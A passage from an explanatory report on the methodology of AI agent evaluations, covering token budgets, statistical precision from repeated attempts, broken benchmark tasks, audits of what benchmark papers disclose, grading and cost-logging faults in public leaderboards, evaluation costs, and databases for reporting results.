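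The teams used completed attempts to estimate how smaller token budgets would affect results. They counted an attempt as a success under a given limit only if it had succeeded without exceeding that limit. Both models' success rates had almost stopped rising before 1 million tokens, and doubling the actual limit from 2.5 to 5 million added almost nothing. Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it often used the tokens to repeat itself. The method assumes that agents would have worked the same way with a smaller budget, which may not be true if they know the limit. Seah and colleagues also caution that more capable models might make better use of a larger budget.

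The uncertainty in the success rates shrank over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off. Extra attempts can't make up for a small number of tasks, as the formula for the variance of an average implies. If agents solve 60% of Intercode's 79 tasks and half the variance is between tasks, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points with one attempt per task, 4.3 with five and 4.1 with ten.

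However, five attempts may not be enough when an evaluator compares two prompts on the same tasks, because much of the variation between tasks cancels out. If the prompts affect all tasks about equally, going from five attempts to ten still cuts the standard error of the difference by almost 30%. Most of this exercise consisted of such comparisons, so the extra attempts were probably worthwhile.

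### Tasks that the agents could not fairly attempt

Some failures came from faults in the tasks or the test environment rather than from the models or settings. A keyword search found signs of environment bugs, such as missing files or timeouts, in 13% of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of Model F's. Both models failed all ten attempts at one task, which required a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, although the file opened normally in a web browser. Another task's instructions referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and this error directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail.

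A keyword search is a crude measure, and agents could still solve many of the affected tasks in other ways. But agents score zero on an unsolvable task with every prompt, tool set and temperature, so each unsolvable task makes these settings look less important than they are.

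## Audits of published papers and leaderboards

The institutes found broken tasks by searching their own transcripts. Outsiders can look for similar faults in other people's results without running any agent. An auditor can judge from a paper and its code whether someone else could repeat the test. If the evaluators also published trajectories, the auditor can recompute the scores and check them against the published ones. An audit can't measure how much a score varies between runs or how another harness would change it, since both require new attempts.

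### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon with both reports and the code, they couldn't tell whether the scores were comparable. They then examined the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older static ones, such as sets of mathematics questions. They gave each paper 1 for each field it disclosed, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none, and used the plain average as its overall score.

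| Field | What full marks require | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Version, prompt, tools, stopping rule and exact environment image | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Sampling method and attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, dollars or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Named categories with counts, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
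| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers got any credit for reporting what its test cost to run, and none identified the exact environment image (the packaged software in which the agent works). Several gave a tag, but maintainers can later attach the same tag to a different image. A digest, a code computed from the image's contents, always refers to the same image.

The paper that introduced SWE-bench, the larger set from which SWE-bench Verified comes, scored only 0.20:

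- Benchmark identity, 0.5. The paper gives the number of problems (2,294) and the rule for success, but no version of the data or the grader.
- Harness, 0. Each model got a prompt and wrote one patch, so the paper describes no tools, stopping rule or image.
- Inference settings, 0.5. The paper says that models always chose the most likely token and had one attempt per problem. It omits the serving engine and the date.
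- Cost, 0. It gives the computing time for training one model, but nothing for the test itself.
- Failures, 0. It discusses typical mistakes without counting them.

Some of these marks are debatable. Under the written scoring rules, a paper gets full marks for inference settings if it states the sampling method and the number of attempts, as the SWE-bench paper does. AgentBench, the highest-scoring agent paper at 0.70, got full marks for these settings although it doesn't name its engine either. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also acknowledge that another auditor might call the harness field inapplicable to SWE-bench. With full marks for inference settings and the harness field excluded, SWE-bench would score 0.38.

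The cost marks are inconsistent too. MBPP, a static programming benchmark, got full marks for reporting the compute used in training, but SWE-bench got none for doing the same. Giving MBPP a zero would lower the static average from 0.66 to 0.59, narrowing the gap with the agent papers but not closing it. The extra harness field slightly raises the agent papers' average, which would be 0.36 without it, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the field lowers it.

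One person scored the papers in a single pass. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor read only the abstract and the repository because a web version of each paper failed to load, so some of their zeros may be wrong. The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later papers that report results on them may disclose more. The scores measure disclosure, not correctness, so a poor experiment can outscore a careful one. The absence of digests is probably the most reliable finding, because checking whether a digest is present requires little judgment.

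Moghadasi and Ghaderi named five problems that kept recurring:

- Harness drift: papers report results on the same benchmark from different harnesses without identifying them.
- Silent subsetting: evaluators run only part of a benchmark, usually to save money, and don't say so.
- Decoding underspecification: the paper names the sampling method but not the engine, the token limit or the way it combined several attempts.
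- Cost invisibility: readers can't tell whether a score took one attempt or the best of a thousand.
- Grader opacity: the paper describes the grader but not its version.

Ana's and Ben's posts have all of these problems except perhaps silent subsetting.

### Failed attempts that disappear

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited the code of 50 popular repositories for training and testing models to see how they handle attempts that crash, return unreadable output or never run. None of the repositories reports the number of such attempts beside the score. Of 51 scoring procedures (one repository has two), 31 drop these attempts without a visible count, 11 include them in the score, and 9 log them elsewhere.

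The way an evaluator scores tasks with no patch can change the gap between two submissions. Two submissions to SWE-bench Verified used the same version of GPT-4o, one with the SWE-agent harness and the other with Agentless. SWE-agent produced no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless produced none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if a missing patch counts as a failure and by 13.3 if the evaluator leaves out each submission's missing patches. Counting missing patches as failures is usually better, since otherwise an agent could raise its score by giving up on hard tasks.

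Masters and colleagues also applied different graders to the same τ-bench trajectories. Scores moved by up to 16.9 points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped ranks. One grader checked the final state of the database, while others compared the agent's tool calls with a reference list, which penalises an agent that reaches the right result with different calls. The largest gap they report, 20.9 points on MLE-bench, is less surprising because it comes from changing what counts as success, from any above-median result to gold medals only.

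### Conversations that never reached the grader

A score can be wrong even when the evaluators have published nearly everything. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recomputed results from two public leaderboards without running any agents and found four faults. Three were in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests agents through shared infrastructure (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2026).

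In τ-bench's airline tasks, the grader checks the database after an agent has dealt with a simulated customer. The grader runs only if the conversation ends with the agent transferring the customer to a human or the customer replying with a stop signal. HAL tested the same models in two harnesses. The Tool-Calling harness, written for this benchmark, nearly always reached one of these endings. HAL's own Generalist harness often sent a closing message and quit. The simulated customer usually didn't answer that message with the stop signal, so the grader never ran and HAL recorded the conversation as a failure.

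The benchmark's grader ran on 98% of the Tool-Calling agent's conversations and 51% of the Generalist agent's. In HAL's published results, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling across nine models on the 41 tasks whose solution uses the database. When Liu ran the grader on the ungraded conversations, Generalist's success rate over all its runs rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap closed.

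But that tie is an average, and Generalist still trailed with seven of the nine models, by 1 to 11 points, and led by 10 or 11 with the other two. Each model had only one or two runs, so many of these gaps could be due to chance. The harnesses also differ in other ways, such as how many steps they allow.

Most of Generalist's gain came from tasks that only require looking something up. An agent passes these tasks whenever the database is unchanged at the end, so it can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's success rate rose only from 28% to 33%. The agent had made the required change in all 23 conversations that newly passed on those tasks. The fault therefore hid real successes, but fewer than the 13-point correction suggests.

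Publishing the share of conversations that reached the grader would have exposed the problem, because few readers would trust a 30% success rate if they saw that only 51% of conversations had been graded. Liu reported the three HAL faults on September 3, 2026, and the maintainers had reproduced all of them by October 7. HAL's airline page still lists the same scores, but it now labels the Generalist scores a lower bound and includes a warning against comparing them directly with Tool-Calling's.

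### Costs counted twice

HAL calculates the cost of each run from its log of model calls. The logging software can record one call twice, once for the outer function that the harness uses and once for the request that this function sends to the provider. Both entries carry the same token count, and HAL's program added them together. Of 134 runs with logs, the total was exactly double the correct figure in 70 and correct in 46.

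The doubling depended on the harness and the provider, so it could distort comparisons between agents. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, all ten runs with one harness had correct costs, while most runs with the other two cost about half the listed amount. An agent that cost $60 could therefore be listed at $120 and look like a worse buy than an equally accurate one correctly listed at $80. HAL listed one Claude Opus 4.1 run at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99, and both are believable prices for fifty airline tasks.

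An evaluator can detect this by dividing the total over all log entries by the total over the outermost entries. A ratio of exactly two is hard to explain any other way. HAL now warns on each benchmark page that some reported costs are too high, but it had not recalculated them by November 3.

### Actions the agent never took

τ-bench's grader works out what the database should contain at the end of a task by resetting it and carrying out the correct actions. The grader and the agent carry out actions through the same function, which adds each one to a list. HAL saved the whole list as the agent's actions, including those the grader had added.

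Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct solution. This didn't change any published score, but it would mislead anyone who counted an agent's actions or trained a model on the records. For tasks with at least two database actions, replaying the saved list of actions gave the recorded result 70% of the time, and 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

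The fix is to label each action with its author (agent, simulated customer or grader) or to let the grader work in a separate copy of the environment. HAL now tells users to remove the grader's actions, which is awkward because some of them are in the middle of the list. Liu also reported the underlying fault to τ-bench's maintainers, who had not replied by November 3.

### New graders for old trajectories

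Benchmarks change after people have published results on them. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, included corrections from users when it released τ³-Bench. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of the 89 tasks. In one, the instructions asked for one database language and the tests expected another. Nine others had broken because they relied on internet resources that changed. The maintainers had pinned the environment images, but pinning an image, even by digest, doesn't pin the outside resources a task uses. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1% from the revision, the most of any agent shown, so scores on version 2.0 are a poor baseline for scores on 2.1.

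Re-grading means running a newer grader on saved trajectories, which avoids paying for new attempts. Liu tried it on three sets of tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

| Tasks | What changed | Effect on scores | What the maintainers had announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Corrected grading code | 4 of 136 pairwise rankings reversed | Old and new scores are not comparable |
| Airline | New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | Models moved by −7 to +2.5 points | The fixes, without a warning about comparability |
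| Telecom | A fault in the re-grading program | Four files fell by 59 to 82 points | Nothing |

The banking fix was correct, but it moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places on the airline tasks. If someone compares a score from a re-graded file with an older score, the difference may come from the change in grader as well as from the agents.

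The telecom scores were wrong because the re-grading program failed to recognise four files from tests in which the agent works alone, without a simulated user. The program identified such files by the agent's name, which was slightly different in these four. It therefore rebuilt the environment without the user's tools, so every recorded call to those tools failed and the expected changes never happened. It printed a warning for each failed call but still produced a score, which in one case fell from 0.99 to 0.17. Liu names no published ranking that relied on these scores, so the errors may not have caused any actual harm.

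These effects would be visible if each score appeared beside the grader's version and every result that a re-grade changes were listed. The program could also stop when too many replayed calls return different results from the original calls. τ²-bench's maintainers published before-and-after tables for the banking tasks and later gave version 2.0 results a separate leaderboard tab. A user has submitted a fix for the telecom fault, but by November 3 the maintainers had neither adopted it nor answered Liu's report.

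### Faults in the tasks themselves

Liu checked only whether the software had applied the benchmarks' rules, which can themselves be wrong. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read 13 agents' trajectories on the 50 airline tasks and found faults in 25 of the tasks. Nine had answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

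The two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the removed tasks. The team started its search with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing tasks that were hard but not faulty would also have raised the average. However, the team checked its list by hand, and another group had already reported many of the same faults. HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks and offers a cleaned set of 26.

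*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major issue in 25.7% of them. The true share could be higher or lower. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of major findings and at least partly agreed with 91%. In a separate check, an automated audit that used trajectories found 14 of 21 problems that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had fixed independently.

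Wang and colleagues compared audits of the task files alone with audits that also used trajectories, on eight benchmarks. Adding trajectories raised the share of tasks flagged with a major issue by 8.5 percentage points. On average, the audits of task files alone flagged only 53% of the major issues found with trajectories, though some of that disagreement may come from the auditing model's inconsistency.

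### Results that reproduce and are still wrong

Nobody could settle the ten-point disagreement that prompted the twelve-paper audit because the reports left out too much about the harness, a problem that more disclosure would have fixed. HAL's 13-point gap was a different kind of problem, because HAL had published its code and logs, and anyone who ran the same code on the same conversations would have got the same false zeros. Before the October corrections, HAL's page *TAU-bench Airline* marked every row as reproduced by the HAL team, including the run with the doubled cost. The token cap in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's Prisoner's Dilemma caused the same kind of reproducible error.

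Evaluators can find such errors only by recomputing a score from more basic records. HAL's archives allowed this because they contained the models' raw outputs as well as the saved lists of actions. The scores did not show that the grader had skipped a conversation, and the action lists alone would have made some idle agents look perfect. By comparing the lists with the raw outputs, Liu could separate the agent's actions from the grader's and then replay them. The airline grader checks a database, so the replay required no new model calls, and the search took a few days.

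Public records also let people check the auditor. Liu's September report counted a conversation as graded only if the grader's actions came at the end of the list. It therefore missed 73 Generalist conversations in which those actions came in the middle, and Liu published a correction in November.

Four faults in two leaderboards don't show how common such errors are elsewhere. But many agent benchmarks have a grader that waits for the run to end, layered logs, or software that changes between versions, so HAL is unlikely to be the only one affected. HAL's corrections appear on web pages, but the archived files are unchanged. Anyone who downloaded the trajectories in August still has 58 records in which agents that did nothing appear to have fully succeeded.

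## What evaluations cost and how budgets shape results

Liu found errors in public leaderboards without paying for new attempts, but testing another harness, prompt or model version requires them. The budget limits how many tasks an evaluator runs, how often, and how long each agent may work, so it can change the score as well as its precision.

### What an agent run costs

For *N* tasks with *m* attempts at each,

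cost = *N* × *m* × (tokens × price + environment + grading)

The terms in brackets are averages for one attempt. Providers charge less for input tokens, which the model reads, than for output tokens, which it writes and which include its reasoning. The environment is the computer that runs the agent's commands. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives 3 cents to $1.92 for a 20-minute session on such a computer, depending on memory. Grading with code costs almost nothing, but grading with a model can be expensive. For PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts grading at $66 per paper with a small model as judge and about $830 with a larger one.

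Most of the tokens in a long attempt are input, because the harness usually resends the whole history at every step. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens per step reads 55,000 tokens in 10 steps and about 5 million in 100. When several agents share a conversation, each also rereads what the others wrote.

Providers reduce this cost through caching. They store the processed beginning of a prompt and charge less when the next request starts the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's prices per million tokens as $8 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $40 for output.

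Suppose Ana runs her three-agent Prisoner's Dilemma on this model. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each message takes 100, and each round's results take 100 (200 with six agents). Each agent makes two requests per round, one for its message and one for its choices, and each reply takes 500 output tokens. Most of those are reasoning tokens, which later prompts don't include.

| Game | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
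|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 5 rounds | 58,500 | 15,000 | $1.07 | $0.70 |
| 6 agents, 5 rounds | 174,000 | 30,000 | $2.59 | $1.52 |
| 3 agents, 50 rounds | 3,285,000 | 150,000 | $32.28 | $7.27 |

Doubling the number of agents triples the input, and playing ten times as many rounds multiplies it by 56. The last column assumes that storing a token in the cache costs 1.25 times the input price, as it does on Anthropic's rate card for the previous generation.

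The cost depends most on the assumed 500 tokens per reply. If the model generated 5,000 tokens per reply, including reasoning, the output for a five-round game would cost $6 instead of $0.60.

If half the variation in cooperation is between games, Ana needs about 200 games per prompt, or 400 in total, to reliably detect a 10-point difference between two prompts. The 400 games would cost about $280 with caching. On GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's table, they would cost about $5 even without caching, if Luna used the same number of tokens.

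The cost of an evaluation depends on how much of the input is cached as well as on the number of tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens for one pass through the company's Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks. At list prices, the output costs $11,000, and the input could cost from about $5,700 if all of it came from the cache to $226,000 if none did.

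List prices are also an incomplete guide to what an evaluation costs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, yet Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra matched Fable 5.1's score on the index at about 40% of the cost per task. The 40-fold gap in token use between two coding harnesses suggests that the harness matters too, although differences in counting may explain part of it.

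### What recent evaluations cost, and who paid

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Some of HAL's cost records count the same call twice, so the true total may be lower. Evaluating one agent cost an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench, the cheapest benchmark, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, the most expensive, where agents carry out tasks on websites.

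More recent evaluations of single models have cost thousands of dollars. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* reports that running the model through the September version of the company's index cost $8,708, or $5.98 per task. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task in November, but the company had changed the index by then, so the difference between the models may not explain the whole increase. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running one agent through PaperBench costs about $9,500 and notes that eight runs of everything on HAL would cost about $320,000.

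Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programs funded HAL, and OpenAI gave it credits for testing OpenAI's models. By April 2026, HAL had stopped adding new models so that its team could work on reliability. By contrast, the team that tested 26 rewordings of prompts on 14 models spent about $80.

### Comparing agents at equal cost

The demand that evaluators report cost with accuracy goes back largely to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). They reran three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and added very simple baselines for comparison. One, "retry", called the model up to five times, stopping once a program passed the example tests supplied with the problem. "Warming" did the same but raised the temperature with each attempt. "Escalation" started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after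 each failure.

Over five runs, the best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than warming. Of the three elaborate agents, Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The developers had credited their agents' scores to planning, reflection or debugging without checking whether plain retries would do as well.

Accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence of a better design, even for readers who don't care about money, because an agent can often raise its accuracy by making more attempts. The experiment is less informative about hard tasks. HumanEval's problems are short and come with tests that an agent can use to decide when to stop, and the team says that reflection and debugging may help on harder benchmarks such as SWE-bench.

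HAL plots accuracy against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the agents that no other agent (or mixture of agents) beats on both. The most expensive model reached the frontier on only one of the nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, one harness with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another with GPT-5 cost $171 and scored 42%. Dollar figures go out of date quickly, though. OpenAI has cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release, so a frontier in dollars can change even if the agents don't. Token counts don't change with prices, but a token from a tiny model counts the same as one from a huge model. Evaluators can report both dollar costs and token counts, with the date of the prices.

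HAL also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. Even if all 21 were decreases, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 15 would occur about 40% of the time by chance. The "high" setting for Anthropic's models was also only 4,096 reasoning tokens. Extra effort often brought no measurable gain on these 2025 models, so it is worth testing before paying for it, but the results don't establish that it lowers accuracy.

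An evaluator can report how an agent's score rises with spending, rather than only its score at a single budget. METR (2026) describes two ways to summarise such a curve: the score at which it levels off, or the spending needed to reach a fixed score. The first is undefined if the curve never levels off, and the second if the agent never reaches the fixed score.

### How a budget gets into the score

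The simplest way to cut costs is to run only part of a benchmark. HAL used a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified and labeled it as such. For an agent that solves half the tasks, a 50-task sample has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so a reader who mistakes the result for a score on all 500 tasks will trust it far too much. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found in their audit that some evaluators don't disclose the subset.

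Limits on steps, tokens or dollars stop some attempts that would have succeeded. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, allows 250 turns where the original OSWorld allowed 100, because its tasks are longer. SWE-agent's developers stopped each attempt at $4. A dollar limit favors cheap models. At current prices, $4 buys 100,000 output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 and 8 million from GPT-6 Luna. The same limit also allows a model more steps after a price cut. In the joint test by government institutes, doubling a limit of 2.5 million tokens hardly changed the scores, so a limit does little harm once it is high enough for the task.

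High costs also lead evaluators to run each model only once. *OSWorld-Pro* follows OSWorld in doing this, and suggests that OSWorld did so because a run can cost thousands of dollars and a score on more than 300 tasks should vary little between runs. But if single tasks vary as much as in the ten-run coding study, the score on 300 tasks has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points between runs, and the scores of two identical agents could differ by 5 points.

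Evaluators sometimes substitute a cheaper model to save money. HAL left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because the run would have cost an estimated $20,000, and tested Claude Sonnet 4 instead. The substitution is harmless when evaluators report it, but a finding about the cheaper model may not hold for the expensive one.

Budget limits can lead evaluators to run some agents fewer times than others. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) tested agents on 30 security puzzles. The team ran its own agents three times per puzzle and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded, but ran Claude Code only once per puzzle because of its token use. Comparing pass@3 for the team's agents with pass@1 for Claude Code favors the team's agents. The paper states the numbers of attempts, so readers can allow for this, but a fairer comparison would use the team's agents' average success rate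 over the three attempts.

### More tasks or more repeats

The variance formula for repeated runs implies that a fixed number of attempts gives the most precise average when each goes to a new task. Repeating tasks reduces only the within-task term, σ_w² / (*N* × *m*), while adding tasks also reduces the between-task term, σ_b² / *N*.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that repeated attempts reduce the variance of a score only up to a limit when the number of tasks is fixed. If the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, two attempts per task cut the variance by a third compared with one, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

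New tasks aren't always free, however. If writing and checking a task costs *c*_task and one attempt costs *c*_attempt, the best number of attempts per task is

*m* = √((*c*_task / *c*_attempt) × (σ_w² / σ_b²))

If each new task costs $50, each attempt costs $2, and scores vary as much between tasks as between attempts at the same task, five attempts per task give the most precise average score for a fixed budget. The best number of attempts rises with the cost of a new task, so a volunteer who writes tasks by hand has more reason to repeat them than one who downloads a benchmark of 500.

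The between-task term drops out if the evaluator runs every task in the set and makes a claim only about those tasks. Wang (2025) warns in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that most evaluators want to know about an ability beyond the particular questions, so they can't leave the term out.

Much of the between-task term also cancels out when two agents attempt the same tasks. The difference between the agents still varies from task to task, but Wang found that this variation is usually smaller than the variation between attempts. On HumanEval, with models that solve about half the problems, comparing two overall averages can detect a gap of about 11 points. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8, and averaging over many attempts as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. If a new prompt helped on every task equally, the between-task term would vanish and repeating a task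 would add as much precision as adding a new one. Someone with only 30 good tasks can still compare two prompts quite precisely by running each task many times.

Another drawback of spending everything on new tasks is that evaluators can't measure an agent's consistency from a single attempt per task. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) propose running every task once and repeating a random selection as a compromise. With 880 coding problems and a budget of 1,100 answers, they repeat 220 problems. In 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower confidence intervals than choosing 1,100 answers at random from five planned runs, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The intervals apply only to the score over those five runs of those 880 problems. The problems also required single answers, so the gain may differ for agents.

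### Who can afford to repeat a test

Volunteers can afford to repeat some evaluations but not others. Ana's 400 games cost less than many hobbies, while one pass through PaperBench costs more than most individuals will spend on a weekend project. Outsiders can't fully reproduce the latest Intelligence Index on any budget, because 60% of it relies on private test sets or held-out answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

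Testing on a small subset of tasks reduces the work less for agent benchmarks than for question-and-answer benchmarks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that evaluators can cut some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same ranking. For agents, the best method it found keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed, which cuts the benchmark by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Evaluators can use such a subset to rank agents, but not to determine their scores on the full benchmark.

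Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to find what share of a benchmark's tasks was enough to agree with the full run about which of two agents was better. Huang allowed at most 5% wrong verdicts in each direction and 25% undecided comparisons. AppWorld needed 15% of its tasks, τ-bench 25%, and SWE-bench Verified 90%. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough.

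The last two results are probably too pessimistic for practical use. Huang treats the full benchmark result as correct even when two agents differ by one task, though a rerun could easily reverse their ranking. When Huang required a lead of 5 or 10 points, SWE-bench Lite needed fewer tasks.

Saved trajectories cost almost nothing to reuse. HAL has published logs with 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, and work like Liu's and Huang's needs only such records. If the logs include repeated attempts, a volunteer can also use them to estimate σ_b² and σ_w² before spending anything. But testing another prompt or harness still requires new attempts, and Ben can't use Ana's logs to run one of her agents in a game with new partners.

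Batch processing also saves money, because Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait. Ana's games have ten steps each, so she could run all 400 in ten batches by sending the same step of every game together. A coding agent with 100 steps would have to wait for 100 batches.

Credits from developers can pay for tests that volunteers couldn't otherwise run, but they create a conflict of interest. A developer can choose to support tests on which its models do well, and an evaluator who hopes for more credits may hesitate to publish a bad result. Even if both are honest, an evaluator with free credits for one company's models may be tempted to give those models more attempts or higher reasoning effort.

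OpenAI gave HAL credits for testing OpenAI's models, while HAL didn't run Anthropic's Opus 4.1 on one benchmark because it lacked the money. This is weak evidence of bias, because Opus 4.1 cost 12 times as much per input token as GPT-5 and the team tested it on the other eight benchmarks. HAL also named its donors and published its logs, so outsiders can check the results. A volunteer who accepts credits can do the same, give every model the same number of attempts, and refuse the donor any say over publication. It is also worth rerunning a few tasks from an ordinary paid account, because the developer knows which account holds the credits and could treat it differently.

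## What a report of an agent run should record

Most volunteers can't afford to repeat a large evaluation, so they depend on what the original team recorded. Several groups have proposed what teams should record, some through public databases with a fixed format and others through forms or guidance. Most of these proposals suit tests of a single model better than games between several models.

### Public databases of results

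The EvalEval Coalition, which describes itself in *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* as a community of more than 500 people, runs a database called Every Eval Ever. By May 2026, the database held over 200,000 results for 22,235 models (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, *Every Eval Ever*, 2026).

Each entry covers one run of one model. Contributors must give the model, the benchmark, the harness, the metric, the score and the source of the result, though they can enter "unknown" for the harness. The prompt, temperature, reply limit and run date are optional, but the entry's creation date is required. For a commercial model, the run date should be required instead, because an entry created in June may describe a run from before the company changed the model in May.

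Contributors often leave the optional fields empty. About 99% of results don't identify the platform that ran the model, although some of those models ran locally, where a different field applies. The temperature and the reply limit each appear in 23% of entries, averaged over the 31 formats results arrived in. One reason for the empty fields is that 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a site for research papers, and a results table in a paper often gives little besides scores.

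Anyone can submit an entry as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared repository. A program checks the format and warns about likely duplicates, and a maintainer reviews the entry before adding it. Neither check establishes that the score is correct. When two sound runs produce different scores, the maintainers keep both. For example, the model LLaMA 65B has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, from two harnesses.

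The coalition's Evaluation Cards website combines these entries with information about the benchmarks and shows readers what is missing. Its reproducibility signal covers eight items: sampling settings, reasoning budget, reply limit, harness, harness version, handling of long contexts, test set and number of attempts. EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* gives the procedure:

1. The program decides which items apply to a result. Context handling and attempts, for instance, apply only to agent tests.
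2. It counts an item as disclosed if the entry fills in at least one field for it. For sampling settings, the temperature alone is enough.
3. It flags the result if any item that applies is undisclosed.

The flag is *G* = 1 − *d*₁ × *d*₂ × … × *d*ₙ, where each *d* is 1 for a disclosed item and 0 for an undisclosed one. A single undisclosed item makes *G* = 1.

The program skips the two items for agents if nothing in an entry shows that the model worked as an agent. This creates a loophole, because an evaluator who forgets to report the number of attempts gets a flag only if the entry mentions the agent setup. The eight items also leave out the prompt, the provider and the date. Two entries that differ only in the format of a persona could therefore both pass every check, even though that difference changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 76 points.

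Model versions can get lost too. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation Cards* that the site treats "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as variants of one name. This makes results easier to match, but "gpt-4-0613" refers only to the June 2023 version, while "gpt-4" was an alias that could point to different versions.

Reuel and colleagues applied an earlier version of the rule and found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one required setting. Every agent benchmark result lacked the agent's plan and its limits. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' reports contained none of the basic settings and the outsiders' contained 17%. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of results now lack a required setting. Both the rule and the collection have changed, so the fall from 96.5%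 doesn't show that reporting has improved. The site says such results "cannot be independently re-run", which is too strong, because the missing settings may be in the original paper or code.

Hugging Face's Community Evals requires the least information. A score needs only a benchmark, a task and a value, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. A date, notes and a link to a fuller record are optional. Anyone can propose a score for any model on the site, and a badge shows whether the score came from the model's author, came from the community, or was independently verified. Authors can hide results on their own models' pages, so a lack of bad scores there is weak evidence that the model has none. Scores are stored with the model's files, so commercial models that have no page on the site can't be included.

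The table compares what the three projects ask for.

| Detail | Every Eval Ever | Checked by Evaluation Cards? | Community Evals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider or serving engine | Optional | No | No field |
| Date of the run | Optional | No | Optional |
| Harness and version | Required, but can be "unknown" | Yes | No field |
| Prompt | Optional | No | No field |
| Sampling settings | Optional | Yes | No field |
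| Reply limit | Optional | Yes | No field |
| Number of attempts | Optional | For agent tests | No field |
| Replies and tool calls | Optional | No | No field |

OpenEval's *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation* describes a separate database that is more useful for checking prompts. It stores over 8 million individual replies, each with the input, system prompt, settings and available tools. Contributors run a validator and then open a pull request, much as they do for Every Eval Ever.

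### Forms, standards and official guidance

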